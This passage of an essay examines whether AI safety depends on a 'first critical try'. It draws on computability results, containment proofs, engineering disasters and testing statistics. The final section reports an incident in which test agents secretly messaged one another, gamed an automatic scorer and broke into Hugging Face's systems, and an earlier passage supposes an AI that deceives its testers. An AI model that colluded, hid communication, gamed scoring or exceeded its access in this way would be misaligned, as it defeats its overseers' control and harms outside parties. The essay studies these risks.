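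Wolfram discussed AI with Yudkowsky for more than four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) in November 2024. Irreducibility came up repeatedly, but it didn't lead Wolfram to Yudkowsky's conclusion. According to MLST's description of the episode, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Wolfram acknowledged risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. A blogger's note on the conversation, *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024), records that Wolfram has long been used to facing computers smarter than he is, and regards the universe as smarter too.

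One listener, in the LessWrong forum post *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, understood Wolfram to accept that training might give an AI a goal nobody intended, but to have no intuition that an arbitrary goal would be lethal. Wolfram seemed to picture possible goals like the possible shapes of mollusc shells, each of which finds some place in the environment.

Irreducibility makes it harder to show that an AI is safe, but equally hard to show that it is dangerous. Two people can therefore agree that there is no shortcut to predicting a system's behaviour and still disagree about whether to fear it. One commenter on the LessWrong post tentatively suggested that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on irreducibility at all.

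### Rice's theorem and the containment proof

The computability argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general procedure can take any program and any input and correctly determine whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever and running forever otherwise. The procedure would be wrong about that program, so it couldn't be correct for every program.

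In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can sort every program correctly into the two groups. For example, a program that checks passwords should accept only one, but a dishonest programmer may have added a second that only he knows. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can determine for every program whether that program accepts exactly one input.

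Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They imagine a checker that takes a program and its input, which may include the state of the world, and determines whether running the program would harm humans. Their proof that no such checker can work for every program has four steps.

1. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$.
2. Write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$, cut off from the outside world, and then does something that harms people.
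3. The new program harms people if $T$ stops, and never gets to the harmful part if $T$ runs forever.
4. A perfect harm-checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program on inputs as complex as the world. Guaranteeing its safety would then require guaranteeing the safety of arbitrary programs, so they conclude that "total containment is, in principle, impossible".

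The word "total" is important, and it doesn't appear in the abstract of their 2016 preprint, which calls containment impossible without that qualification. The 2021 version also adds a passage acknowledging that researchers make progress on other unsolvable problems by accepting approximate answers. In the best case, Alfonseca and colleagues write, a checker's error rate could be made as small as we like but never zero. Premise 4 is about the level of confidence the stakes require, which is less than certainty. If the error rate could be made that small, the theorem wouldn't prevent us from reaching that level.

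An error rate is an average over many programs, so a checker that is wrong about only one program in a billion could still be wrong about the one AI that matters, especially if that AI had been looking for ways to pass. The theorem doesn't bear on this worry, which is about a particular system and a particular checker.

### Programs that developers can check

The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which takes AI catastrophe seriously, published a reply within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem concerns *arbitrary* programs, whereas developers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

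A developer can also write a program so that it is easy to check. If the password program only compares what the user types with one stored word, a reader can see that there is no second password. Engineers have used methods like this, called formal verification, to guarantee that an operating system is correctly implemented. A checker can approve the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, including many that would have been harmless. Rice's theorem allows this because the checker doesn't have to identify every safe program, and a cautious developer needs only one useful program that passes.

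Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or climate change couldn't be restricted that way. CSER answers that developers could build even a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in theory, but people choose what to calculate for reasons, and nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

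I think CSER is right about the theorem, but its reply leaves a large practical gap. The AI systems that worry people today are trained networks with billions of weights, which nobody wrote line by line or designed to be easy to check. Developers could build a checkable system, but they might not, and it might be less capable than the systems it competes with. CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences and calls this a great potential source of risk.

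The containment proof is also limited because it relies on unlimited time. A computer can always determine whether a program does something harmful in its first billion steps on a known input by running it in isolation for that many steps and checking. The question is undecidable only when there is no limit on the number of steps. People who worry about a takeover mostly care about the next few years or decades, and undecidability doesn't apply to a fixed period. Someone would still have to run the program to find out what it does, which is the obstacle Bedau describes.

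### Predicting a stronger player

Yampolskiy gives a proof that doesn't depend on computability. Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

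The idea is older than the proof and is easiest to see in chess. If the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had known exactly where it would move, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, named the resulting state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In Arbital's account, people who face a sufficiently intelligent program become less confident about its exact actions and *more* confident about where those actions will lead. Deep Blue's programmers didn't know its next move, but they knew it would try to win. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, described this in 2008 as "a weird balance" between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes.

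The proof has a gap, because a person who has a copy of a system and knows what input it will receive can predict it even if its mind is far superior to their own. For example, anyone can run a chess program on a phone, see its move and announce it before the program plays it on a real board, without getting any better at chess. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* avoids this gap by limiting the claim to prediction "without machine aid".

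Yampolskiy's proof is also about predicting *every* decision, which safety doesn't require. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's whole game but can be fairly sure that the grandmaster won't resign when she is about to give checkmate. Yampolskiy himself allows that people can make statistical predictions that are better than chance, and he concludes that "100% safe AI" is impossible while "Safer AI" is not. As with the bottle of water, the lack of complete certainty is too weak a reason for alarm.

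How much Vingean uncertainty supports the first-critical-try argument depends on what the people in charge are trying to do. If they plan to stop a hostile AI by blocking its moves one by one, they are in serious trouble, because they can't list the moves. A particular worry on Arbital is an AI that uses facts we don't know in strategies we wouldn't recognise as winning even if somebody described them to us. Arbital compares this to the tenth century trying to contain the twentieth.

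If the people in charge rely on the AI having good aims, they have much less need to predict its moves. A chess player who hires a grandmaster to play for him doesn't need to foresee her moves, as long as he knows she wants to win. Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had written the rule by which it chose its moves, but developers of a trained network have no such rule to read and have to infer its aims from its behaviour. The uncertainty that matters for premise 4 is therefore mostly about the system's aims, and people would face it even with an AI no cleverer than themselves.

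### Why weak emergence is not sufficient

Weak emergence doesn't by itself make premise 4 true, because people can still predict weakly emergent behavior by running the system. Developers can run an exact copy of an AI, but they can't copy the rest of the world, which supplies the AI's input.

Bedau notes that predicting an open system, one that outside events can affect, requires knowing all those events in advance. An AI trying to gain power would be about as open as a system can be. A faithful run would have to include all the events that could affect the AI, and only the real world includes them all, but the run isn't safe there. The obstacle is therefore that no run is both safe and faithful, which is premise 3, and weak emergence doesn't establish that premise.

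Even without a faithful run, people can often predict weakly emergent behaviour from other runs, as they can with gliders. Bedau describes a more demanding example, a computer model of evolution in which simulated creatures search for food, guided by genes that mutate slightly when the creatures reproduce. When researchers fixed the mutation rate, the population did best at rates just below a critical band, very roughly between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. They inferred that these rates balance keeping old strategies with trying new ones. If so, a mutation rate that could itself evolve should fall towards the band, and it did. They then scrambled the genes for finding food in every creature at once, which made the old strategies worthless. The average mutation rate rose sharply and later fell back, as the idea implied. The researchers could find the details of each run only by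 running it, but they had predicted its general course from what they had learned under other conditions.

Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld showing that some computationally irreducible processes become predictable when one ignores the small details. Similarly, language models' average error follows a smooth curve, even though nobody can foresee each word that a new model will write. *Setting the Demons Loose*, a philosophical paper about Wolfram's idea, argues that irreducibility guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence.

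Premise 4 is about a prediction of this broad kind. People need to know whether the AI would act to disempower humanity if it could, not exactly which words it will send to which computer and when. That might be easy or very hard to predict from earlier behaviour, depending on whether the earlier behaviour is representative. Someone who says that it isn't may well be right, but they are then using the practical reading of unpredictability rather than claiming that prediction is limited in principle.

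### Why weak emergence is not necessary

The payroll program shows that very simple systems can also fail irreversibly on the first try. Any programmer could have found its fault by reading one line, so the fault was neither weakly emergent nor undecidable, but nobody found it. By the replacement test, the first-critical-try argument therefore doesn't require weak emergence. Even if a critic proved that there is a shortcut for predicting the behaviour of every neural network, they would still have to show that developers will find the shortcut in time and have the measurements it requires.

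The same applies to the mathematical results. Even if Turing and Rice had been wrong and a perfect checker for all programs existed, it might take longer than the age of the universe to check a large network.

### When theory can't replace the missing test

Weak emergence does add something to the argument. Engineers often manage without a full test because they have a theory. They can calculate how much a new bridge will carry from the dimensions of its beams and the strength of its steel, without loading it until it collapses. If AI behaviour were like this, premise 3 could be true and cause little trouble, since developers would calculate what they couldn't test in advance.

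Weakly emergent behaviour doesn't allow that kind of calculation. In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, Schmickl (2022) found that simple models of the whole Game of Life grid predicted its large-scale behaviour well, but only after he had fitted them to data from actual runs. A model that worked upwards from the rule for single cells failed significantly, although that rule is complete and short. Despite the paper's title, this isn't strong emergence in the sense used here, because anyone can still deduce the result by running the game. A developer who also had to rely on fitted models, but had no data from critical conditions, could fit them only to data from safer conditions.

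How much weight this deserves is uncertain. Nobody has proved that the dangerous behaviour of an AI would be weakly emergent, and researchers have studied large networks for only a few years, so their failure to find a shortcut is modest evidence that none exists. Some questions about an AI can also be answered without running it. Finding out exactly what it will write next may require running it, but anyone can see that a computer with no network connection won't send an email. Somebody might also be able to look inside an AI and work out whether it would seize power. Until somebody does, developers have to rely on tests that people can survive.

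## The view that a practical failure to test is enough

Yudkowsky makes the argument in practical terms. In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, he imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that turned out to work. He thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months with that book, and that the danger lies in having to make the first critical try without it.

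He compares this to the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks put each neuron's total through an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, which passes training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers later found that a much simpler rule, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero, works better. They could have used this rule earlier. Yudkowsky expects the first dangerous AI to use methods as poor as the sigmoid, because people won't have found the better ones in time.

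If he is right, extra years of research might make premise 4 false on the practical reading, though they would do little about behaviour that nobody could predict even in principle. People would then have a reason to delay the critical try, and critics could answer the argument by showing that researchers will learn enough before it comes.

Yudkowsky also sets a low standard for success, writing in the same preamble that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That low standard makes premise 4 harder to defend, because he has to show that developers can't predict good behaviour even to it.

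Carlsmith's bottle of water shows that having only one try doesn't settle the practical claim, which is about evidence. If the man in that example found an unlabelled bottle in a chemistry laboratory, he would still have one try, and the water might be just as pure, but he would have no good reason to drink it. Carlsmith makes a similar point about AI in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, saying that the default path could be objectively safe even if subjectively risky.

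### Viking 1 and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay on irretrievability supports the practical claim with three cases in which people prepared for years and still failed. One was NASA's Viking 1 lander, which reached Mars in July 1976. Its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio so they could repair some faults from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the ageing battery. By Yudkowsky's account, the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. Engineers spent several months trying to regain contact, according to *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission.

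Yudkowsky argues that having a way to make repairs doesn't remove the underlying problem, because the repair system itself may be faulty. This matters for premise 2 because a developer who plans to correct an AI after releasing it needs the AI, or whoever controls the computers it runs on, to keep accepting corrections.

The Maginot Line was a chain of forts that France began building in 1929 to stop a sudden German attack. The French left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross it, which would give France time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans crossed faster, and France fell within weeks. Yudkowsky uses this case against people who say that AI development will involve many tries. France had fought Germany before and could survive losing skirmishes, but it couldn't lose the war and then build a better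 line.

### How NASA lost Mars Observer

The third case is the easiest to check, because NASA appointed an independent board to investigate it. Mars Observer left Earth in September 1992 to study Mars from orbit. Its main engines burned a fuel and an oxidizer, two liquids that ignite as soon as they touch. Helium was meant to push both liquids from their tanks into the engines, and it reached the two tanks through connected pipes. One-way valves, called check valves, were meant to stop either liquid from creeping back through the pipes towards the other.

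On 21 August 1993, about three days before Mars Observer was due to fire its engines and enter orbit, its computer began to let the helium into the tanks, using small explosive charges to open the valves. Engineers had programmed the spacecraft to switch off its radio transmitter first because they worried that the shock might damage it. They expected 14 minutes of silence, but controllers never received another signal, according to JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*.

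With no wreckage and no data from the moment of failure, the Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) had to work by elimination. It considered about 60 ways in which the spacecraft could have failed. It ruled out random faults because they were unlikely to strike during those 14 minutes after eleven uneventful months. It also ruled out faults that couldn't have silenced the spacecraft immediately and permanently. The board concluded that oxidizer had most probably leaked past the check valves during the journey and condensed in the cold pipes. The rush of helium would have pushed it into the fuel line, where it would have ignited and burst the pipe. Escaping gas would have sent the spacecraft into a spin, and leaking fuel could have damaged its wiring.

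Several tests after the loss supported this explanation. JPL measured leakage through valves of the same type and estimated that one or two grams of oxidizer could have leaked through in eleven months, even if the valves were working normally. The board calculated that burning about a fiftieth of a gram would heat a centimetre of the titanium pipe by 500°C, leaving the metal with almost no strength. Air Force researchers then mixed the two liquids in steel pipes. Very little happened in ten of the twelve tests, but in one the steel bulged, which implied a pressure of 11,000 to 12,000 pounds per square inch. The spacecraft's thinner titanium pipes had burst at 10,500 to 12,500 pounds per square inch.

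The board did not regard this as proof and left open three other possible causes: a failed pressure regulator, a part that shot out of an explosive valve and hit something, and a short circuit. Yudkowsky also gives the leak as the best guess, but he says the explosion happened when the engine restarted. In fact, the spacecraft fell silent 68 hours before the engine was due to fire. This mistake doesn't affect his argument.

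### The test that nobody ran

How well NASA had prepared matters more. Yudkowsky claims that experience with earlier probes, tests in space-like conditions, exact knowledge of the physical laws and a great deal of careful thought were together not enough. He is right about the physics, since the board's preferred explanation involves no new science and everyone knew that the two liquids ignite on contact.

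Engineers had accepted the check valves because of their record on satellites orbiting the Earth, where a slow leak matters much less. The board called this reliance unjustified and described it as a "heritage trap". It also found no evidence that anyone had checked the whole pressurization system after assembling it.

NASA also changed its plan for using the valves late in the project. It originally meant to pressurize the tanks five days after launch. In February 1992, seven months before launch, managers decided to wait until the spacecraft reached Mars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Change in Mars Observer’s Flight Plan May Have Caused Its Demise* (1994). Someone had reminded them that the similar system on the Viking missions had leaked after being pressurized early. The valves therefore had to keep the liquids apart for eleven months in the cold. The project manager, Glenn Cunningham,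 later admitted that the team had probably not analysed the new conditions enough.

Accounts differ on how carefully people considered the change. The Los Angeles Times reported that nobody at the contractor, JPL or NASA headquarters had questioned it, but in the same article a member of the board said the team had debated it extensively. The board mentioned the decision in the body of its report but left it out of the summary. The board's chairman called the omission an oversight, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss*.

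If the board's explanation is right, the engineers had learned from an earlier leak and caused a worse one while trying to avoid a repeat. They could have found the problem on the ground, since JPL tested the valves within months of the loss using ordinary laboratory equipment. The failure was therefore unpredictable only in the practical sense that nobody had run the right test, apparently because nobody had seen that the new plan made it necessary.

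This supports the practical reading, though less strongly than Yudkowsky suggests. The board's findings make the loss of Mars Observer look more like a lapse that a better-run project might have avoided, whereas he presents it as a case where serious people did almost everything anyone could do. Yudkowsky could reply that AI companies will have lapses too, and that they start from a worse position. He argues in his essay that a space engineer begins with a design that should work for well-understood reasons, while AI developers have no such understanding of what goes on inside their systems.

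He also chose these cases because they ended badly. Viking 1 landed successfully on Mars, though nobody could rehearse the landing there. The cases show that careful people sometimes fail on an irreversible first try, but not how often.

### Failures without a lapse

Some failures happen even when nobody has been careless. In *"737-Cabriolet"* (2011), the sociologist John Downer calls one class of them epistemic accidents, which happen because engineers hold a false belief for good reasons.

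Downer's main example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its roof in flight in 1988. One flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing's engineers had expected a growing crack to stop at reinforcing strips in the aircraft's skin and open a small flap, which would let the air out safely. Their tests supported this. But on the old Aloha aircraft, many tiny cracks beside neighbouring rivets had joined up, and the skin tore straight past the strips.

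Downer's explanation is that every test depends on judgements about which differences between the test and real use matter. Engineers can test some of those judgements, but the new tests depend on further judgements of the same kind. He concludes that even a perfectly run organisation will have some accidents, and more with a new design, because it has less experience with which to correct its beliefs.

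The official investigators, by contrast, put most of the blame on the airline for failing to find the damage during maintenance. Still, if Downer's general argument is right, it supports the practical reading better than Mars Observer does, because greater diligence would not remove the uncertainty he describes. But he doesn't show that this uncertainty is large. Airliners rarely crash, partly because the industry has learned from earlier crashes. On a first critical try, developers would face the uncertainty with no chance to learn from an accident.

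### How much a clean test record proves

Statistics gives a rough measure of the uncertainty that remains after testing. Suppose that a system fails each trial with probability $p$, independently of the other trials. The chance that it passes $n$ trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians commonly ask how high $p$ could be before such a clean record had less than a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

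The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The result is called the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Whether a bound is good enough depends on how often people will use the system. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, a system that met 1,000 dangerous situations would have a 63% chance of failing in at least one of them.

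The formula assumes that the trials are independent, so developers can't improve the bound by asking nearly the same question 3,000 times. It also assumes that the trials come from the same mix of situations as real use, which is much harder to ensure. If the trials leave out a situation that could arise in real use, such as a deliberate attack, even 3,000 successes don't show how the system would behave in it.

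Suppose that a fraction $q$ of real situations is of a kind that the tests leave out, and that the system fails in those situations with probability $r$. Its overall failure rate is then

$$(1-q)\,p + q\,r.$$

Testing puts a limit only on $p$. If 1% of real situations are of the untested kind and the system fails in half of them, its overall failure rate is at least 0.5%, no matter how many tests it has passed. Under premise 3, developers can't sample critical conditions at all, so $q$ is 1 for the critical try. That removes $p$ from the formula, so a clean test record puts no limit on the risk. Developers would need some other reason to think the system will behave as it did in the tests.

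### When the stakes call for extreme reliability

Engineers faced the problem of numbers long before anyone applied it to AI. Aviation regulators want a critical system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the formula above, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing ten thousand copies day and night would still take 34 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

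In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a person should believe after watching a program run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. If that person began with no idea of the failure rate, and treated every rate as equally likely, the probability that the program will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

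$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has a 99% chance of getting through the next 10 hours but only a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000. To be confident about a very long run, one has to test for even longer or start with strong evidence of another kind. Littlewood and Strigini considered other kinds, such as mathematical proof and good development methods, and thought they would help but couldn't justify claiming a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

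This result applies only partly to AI. Developers can run millions of short tests of a language model at once, so they can collect far more trials than an aircraft manufacturer can. Yudkowsky's low standard also greatly reduces the number of trials needed. If a 5% chance of failure on a single critical try were acceptable, about 60 clean trials would be enough, provided they were representative. The only difficulty would be meeting that condition. The number of trials matters more to people who think a 5% chance of extinction is far too high. Keeping the risk below one in a million would take about three million clean trials, all of them representative.

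### Warnings that people had and didn't use

Critics can object that several of these disasters were predictable in practice, because somebody had predicted them or could easily have done so. The Viking 1 team would probably have caught its mistake before sending the update if it had checked which parts of the computer's memory the update would overwrite.

The French army had a more specific warning. In 1938 General André-Gaston Prételat ran an exercise in which a German force crossed the Ardennes and reached the river Meuse in about 60 hours. The commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, thought Prételat was too pessimistic. In 1940 the Germans took about as long as Prételat had estimated. Yudkowsky mentions in his essay that the French ignored war game results, so he doesn't claim that nobody could have seen the attack coming.

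He also mentions the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, which exploded in 1986 although its designers had a worked-out theory of why it was safe. Operators stopped the reactor by lowering control rods into it, but a flaw in the rods' design meant that this could briefly increase the power at the bottom. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group reported in *INSAG-7* (1992) that engineers had observed this effect at another plant in 1983. The chief designer told other plants that he would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but he never did. Many of the people responsible thought the conditions that would make the effect dangerous could never arise.

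These cases weaken the claim that the failures came from a lack of knowledge, but they don't make the first critical try any safer, because people may still fail to act on a warning.

### Whether the argument could do with even less

Premise 4 could therefore be the still weaker claim that the people in charge will not act on an adequate prediction, whether or not anybody has made one. Premise 5 is currently the claim that failure is likely enough to matter if there is no adequate prediction, so it would have to cover predictions that people ignore as well. This change hardly strengthens premise 5, because a correct prediction that a system is dangerous is itself a reason to expect failure if its developers run it anyway.

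By the replacement test, the argument doesn't strictly require even practical unpredictability, because it could rest on the behaviour of companies and governments instead. That would be a different argument from Yudkowsky's, with different remedies. Developers who don't know enough need more research and better tests, but if they know enough and go ahead anyway, somebody else needs the power to stop them.

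It is often hard to tell these two situations apart, because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the others. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever somebody makes toast, the family upstairs can't tell when there is a real fire. Prételat's exercise may have looked to Gamelin like one pessimistic scenario among many. At Chernobyl, people had predicted the effect of the rods but not that operators would create the conditions for it. A warning that nobody can distinguish from a false alarm doesn't provide the confidence that premise 4 requires, so many of the "ignored" predictions are cases of practical unpredictability.

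A clearer case would be a developer whose own tests repeatedly show that a system deceives its testers. That developer would already know enough to hold the system back, and the outcome would depend on whether the developer did so.

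## Whether dangerous combinations can be tested in advance

Disasters often need several conditions at once. If the investigation board was right about Mars Observer, a tiny leak of oxidizer destroyed the spacecraft because managers had decided to leave the tanks unpressurized for eleven months. Tighter valves would have prevented the loss, and a wait of only five days probably would have too.

People who accept the practical reading of premise 4 can disagree about why such combinations go untested. Optimists think developers could test them but mostly don't bother. If the optimists are right, more careful testing might make premise 4 false. Pessimists think nobody could safely test the combinations that matter most when the AI is dangerous.

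### What an interaction is

An interaction is a combined effect of two or more factors that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to pay invoices. The company wants to know how often the agent breaks its rules when the deadline is impossible to meet and when the agent can access employees' passwords. The percentages in this table are invented.

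| | No access to passwords | Access to passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable deadline | 0% | 1% |
| Impossible deadline | 1% | 40% |

If the two effects simply added up, the agent would break the rules in 2% of tasks when both factors were present. It does so in 40%, so the interaction accounts for 38 percentage points:

$$40 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 38.$$

A thousand trials with each factor alone would give the company a fair estimate of the two 1% failure rates, but wouldn't reveal the 40% rate when both factors are present. That combination is easy to test, though. Ten trials would almost certainly reveal the problem, because an agent that fails 40% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of getting through all ten without a failure. A few hundred trials would let the company predict the failure rate quite accurately.

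Some writers would call such an effect emergent, because it arises only when the parts of a system interact. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives the example of an electricity market where AI trading agents collude without an explicit agreement. Testing the agents together might reveal collusion that testing each one alone could miss.

### Covering many combinations with few tests

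Twenty factors that are each either on or off can combine in $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ ways, which may be too many to test. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, reduces the number of tests by trying many smaller combinations in each one. Every test sets all twenty factors, so it tries one combination of settings for each of the 190 pairs. Eight well-chosen tests are enough to try every pair in all four ways: both off, both on, and each on alone.

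Eight tests are enough if every factor is off in the first test and each factor is on in exactly four of the other seven, with a different set of four for each factor. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, so there are enough sets for twenty factors.

Any two factors are both off in the first test. Each factor is on in four of the remaining seven tests, so any two must be on together in at least one. No two factors are on in the same set of four tests, so each is also on at least once while the other is off. The mathematician Gyula Katona, and independently Daniel Kleitman and Joel Spencer, proved in 1973 that seven tests can do this for at most 15 factors, so eight is the minimum for twenty.

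An AI agent may fail only some of the time, so developers would have to repeat each test. Running each test ten times would still take only 80 trials, which would almost certainly expose a pair of factors that causes failure 40% of the time regardless of the other factors.

Covering larger combinations of values takes more tests, but far fewer than testing every possible input. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) considers a program with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, which gives $10^{20}$ possible combinations. One software tool could cover every pair of values with 180 tests, and about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of four. That is too many to write by hand, but a computer can generate them.

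### How many conditions real failures need

These savings help only if most failures need few conditions. Richard Kuhn and his colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began to study this in 1999. They went through reports of software failures and counted how many conditions had to hold at the same time to cause each one. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, it takes two conditions to cause the failure.

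| Software | What the researchers examined | Failures that needed only one or two conditions | Most conditions that any failure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 product recalls | 97% | 4 |
| Mozilla web browser and Apache web server | Bug reports on early releases | More than 70% | 6 |
| NASA system for scientific data | 329 error reports | 93% | Between 4 and 6 |

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) reports that 67% of the failures in the NASA system needed only one condition and 98% needed three or fewer. Kuhn's *Our Research Program* reports that later work found the same limit of about six conditions in thousands of failure reports. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore describes tests that cover all combinations of four to six factors as "effectively exhaustive", but warns that they can't guarantee finding every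 defect.

This is the optimists' best evidence. If AI failures followed the same pattern, the number of combinations alone would not stop developers from finding most of the dangerous ones.

The evidence has limits even for ordinary software. In *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, Kuhn calls the data "certainly not conclusive". A failure that needs ten conditions will rarely happen, so people will rarely report it, and the reports may make failures look simpler than they are. The medical study also left out 233 of 342 recalls because the records lacked enough detail.

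Testing only pairs can also miss many faults. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that the share of faults that pair testing could find ranged from 50% to 97% in other studies. One system they discuss, NASA's Remote Agent, is closer to an AI agent than a web browser is. It planned and carried out operations on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Pair testing found more than 80% of certain flaws in its planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

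Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events. An AI agent that works for days is an extreme case, because each thing it reads or does can affect what it does next.

Testers can miss even failures that require only one condition. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because it had a higher horizontal speed than the older Ariane 4, which made a number in its software too large to convert. Testing every pair of factors would not have caught this if the tests covered only Ariane 4's speeds.

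### Testing a smaller version of the whole

Nuclear engineers have a problem more like the one in premise 3. They want to know whether emergency cooling will work in a full-size power station, but they can't cause a serious accident in one to find out. So they rely on two kinds of experiment.

Separate-effects tests examine one phenomenon at a time, such as how quickly water cools a bundle of overheated metal rods. Integral tests use a smaller version of the whole plant, where the pumps, pipes and heat source affect one another. For example, operators at the LOFT facility in Idaho deliberately let the cooling water escape from a working reactor with about a sixtieth of the power of a commercial one. Engineers compare the results of both kinds of test with a computer model's predictions, then use the model to calculate what would happen at full size.

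The smaller plant doesn't behave exactly like the large one, a problem that engineers call scaling distortion. A water tank built at a tenth of the original length, width and height has a hundredth of the wall area but only a thousandth of the volume. Each litre of water has ten times as much wall around it, so heat from the walls affects it much more. The engineers can allow for this because they know the laws of heat flow. They can also build several test plants with different distortions and check whether the computer model predicts how each one behaves.

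AI developers could try something similar by giving a system a small amount of power, such as control of a simulated company, and watching what it does. But they have no established theory of how to correct the results for the difference between a company and the world.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can use a known weakness to break into a piece of software. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI ran them in isolated environments without many of the safeguards in its public products.

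Two researchers from METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

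The agents' assigned tasks didn't involve attacking Hugging Face. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, and they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer instead. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had already worked out answers the scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly believed it would also check how they got them.

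In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, agents that kept working for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their own tasks. Several findings support this explanation. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board. Agents also got further by working together, and Wijk and colleagues doubt that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could have reached some of the same milestones alone.

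The missing safeguards also seem to have mattered. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software.

This evidence isn't enough to fill in a full version of the invoice table. Measuring the interaction would require knowing how often agents attack outside systems when each factor is present alone, and neither report gives those rates. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site, couldn't run the main model themselves and had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents that often made mistakes. The combination probably mattered, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the behaviour would have occurred without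 it.

The word "unexpected" also needs qualifying. By OpenAI's account, agents in training were leaving messages for one another in May. In late June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, and the people on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents used a shared service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incidents understood what the message board meant.

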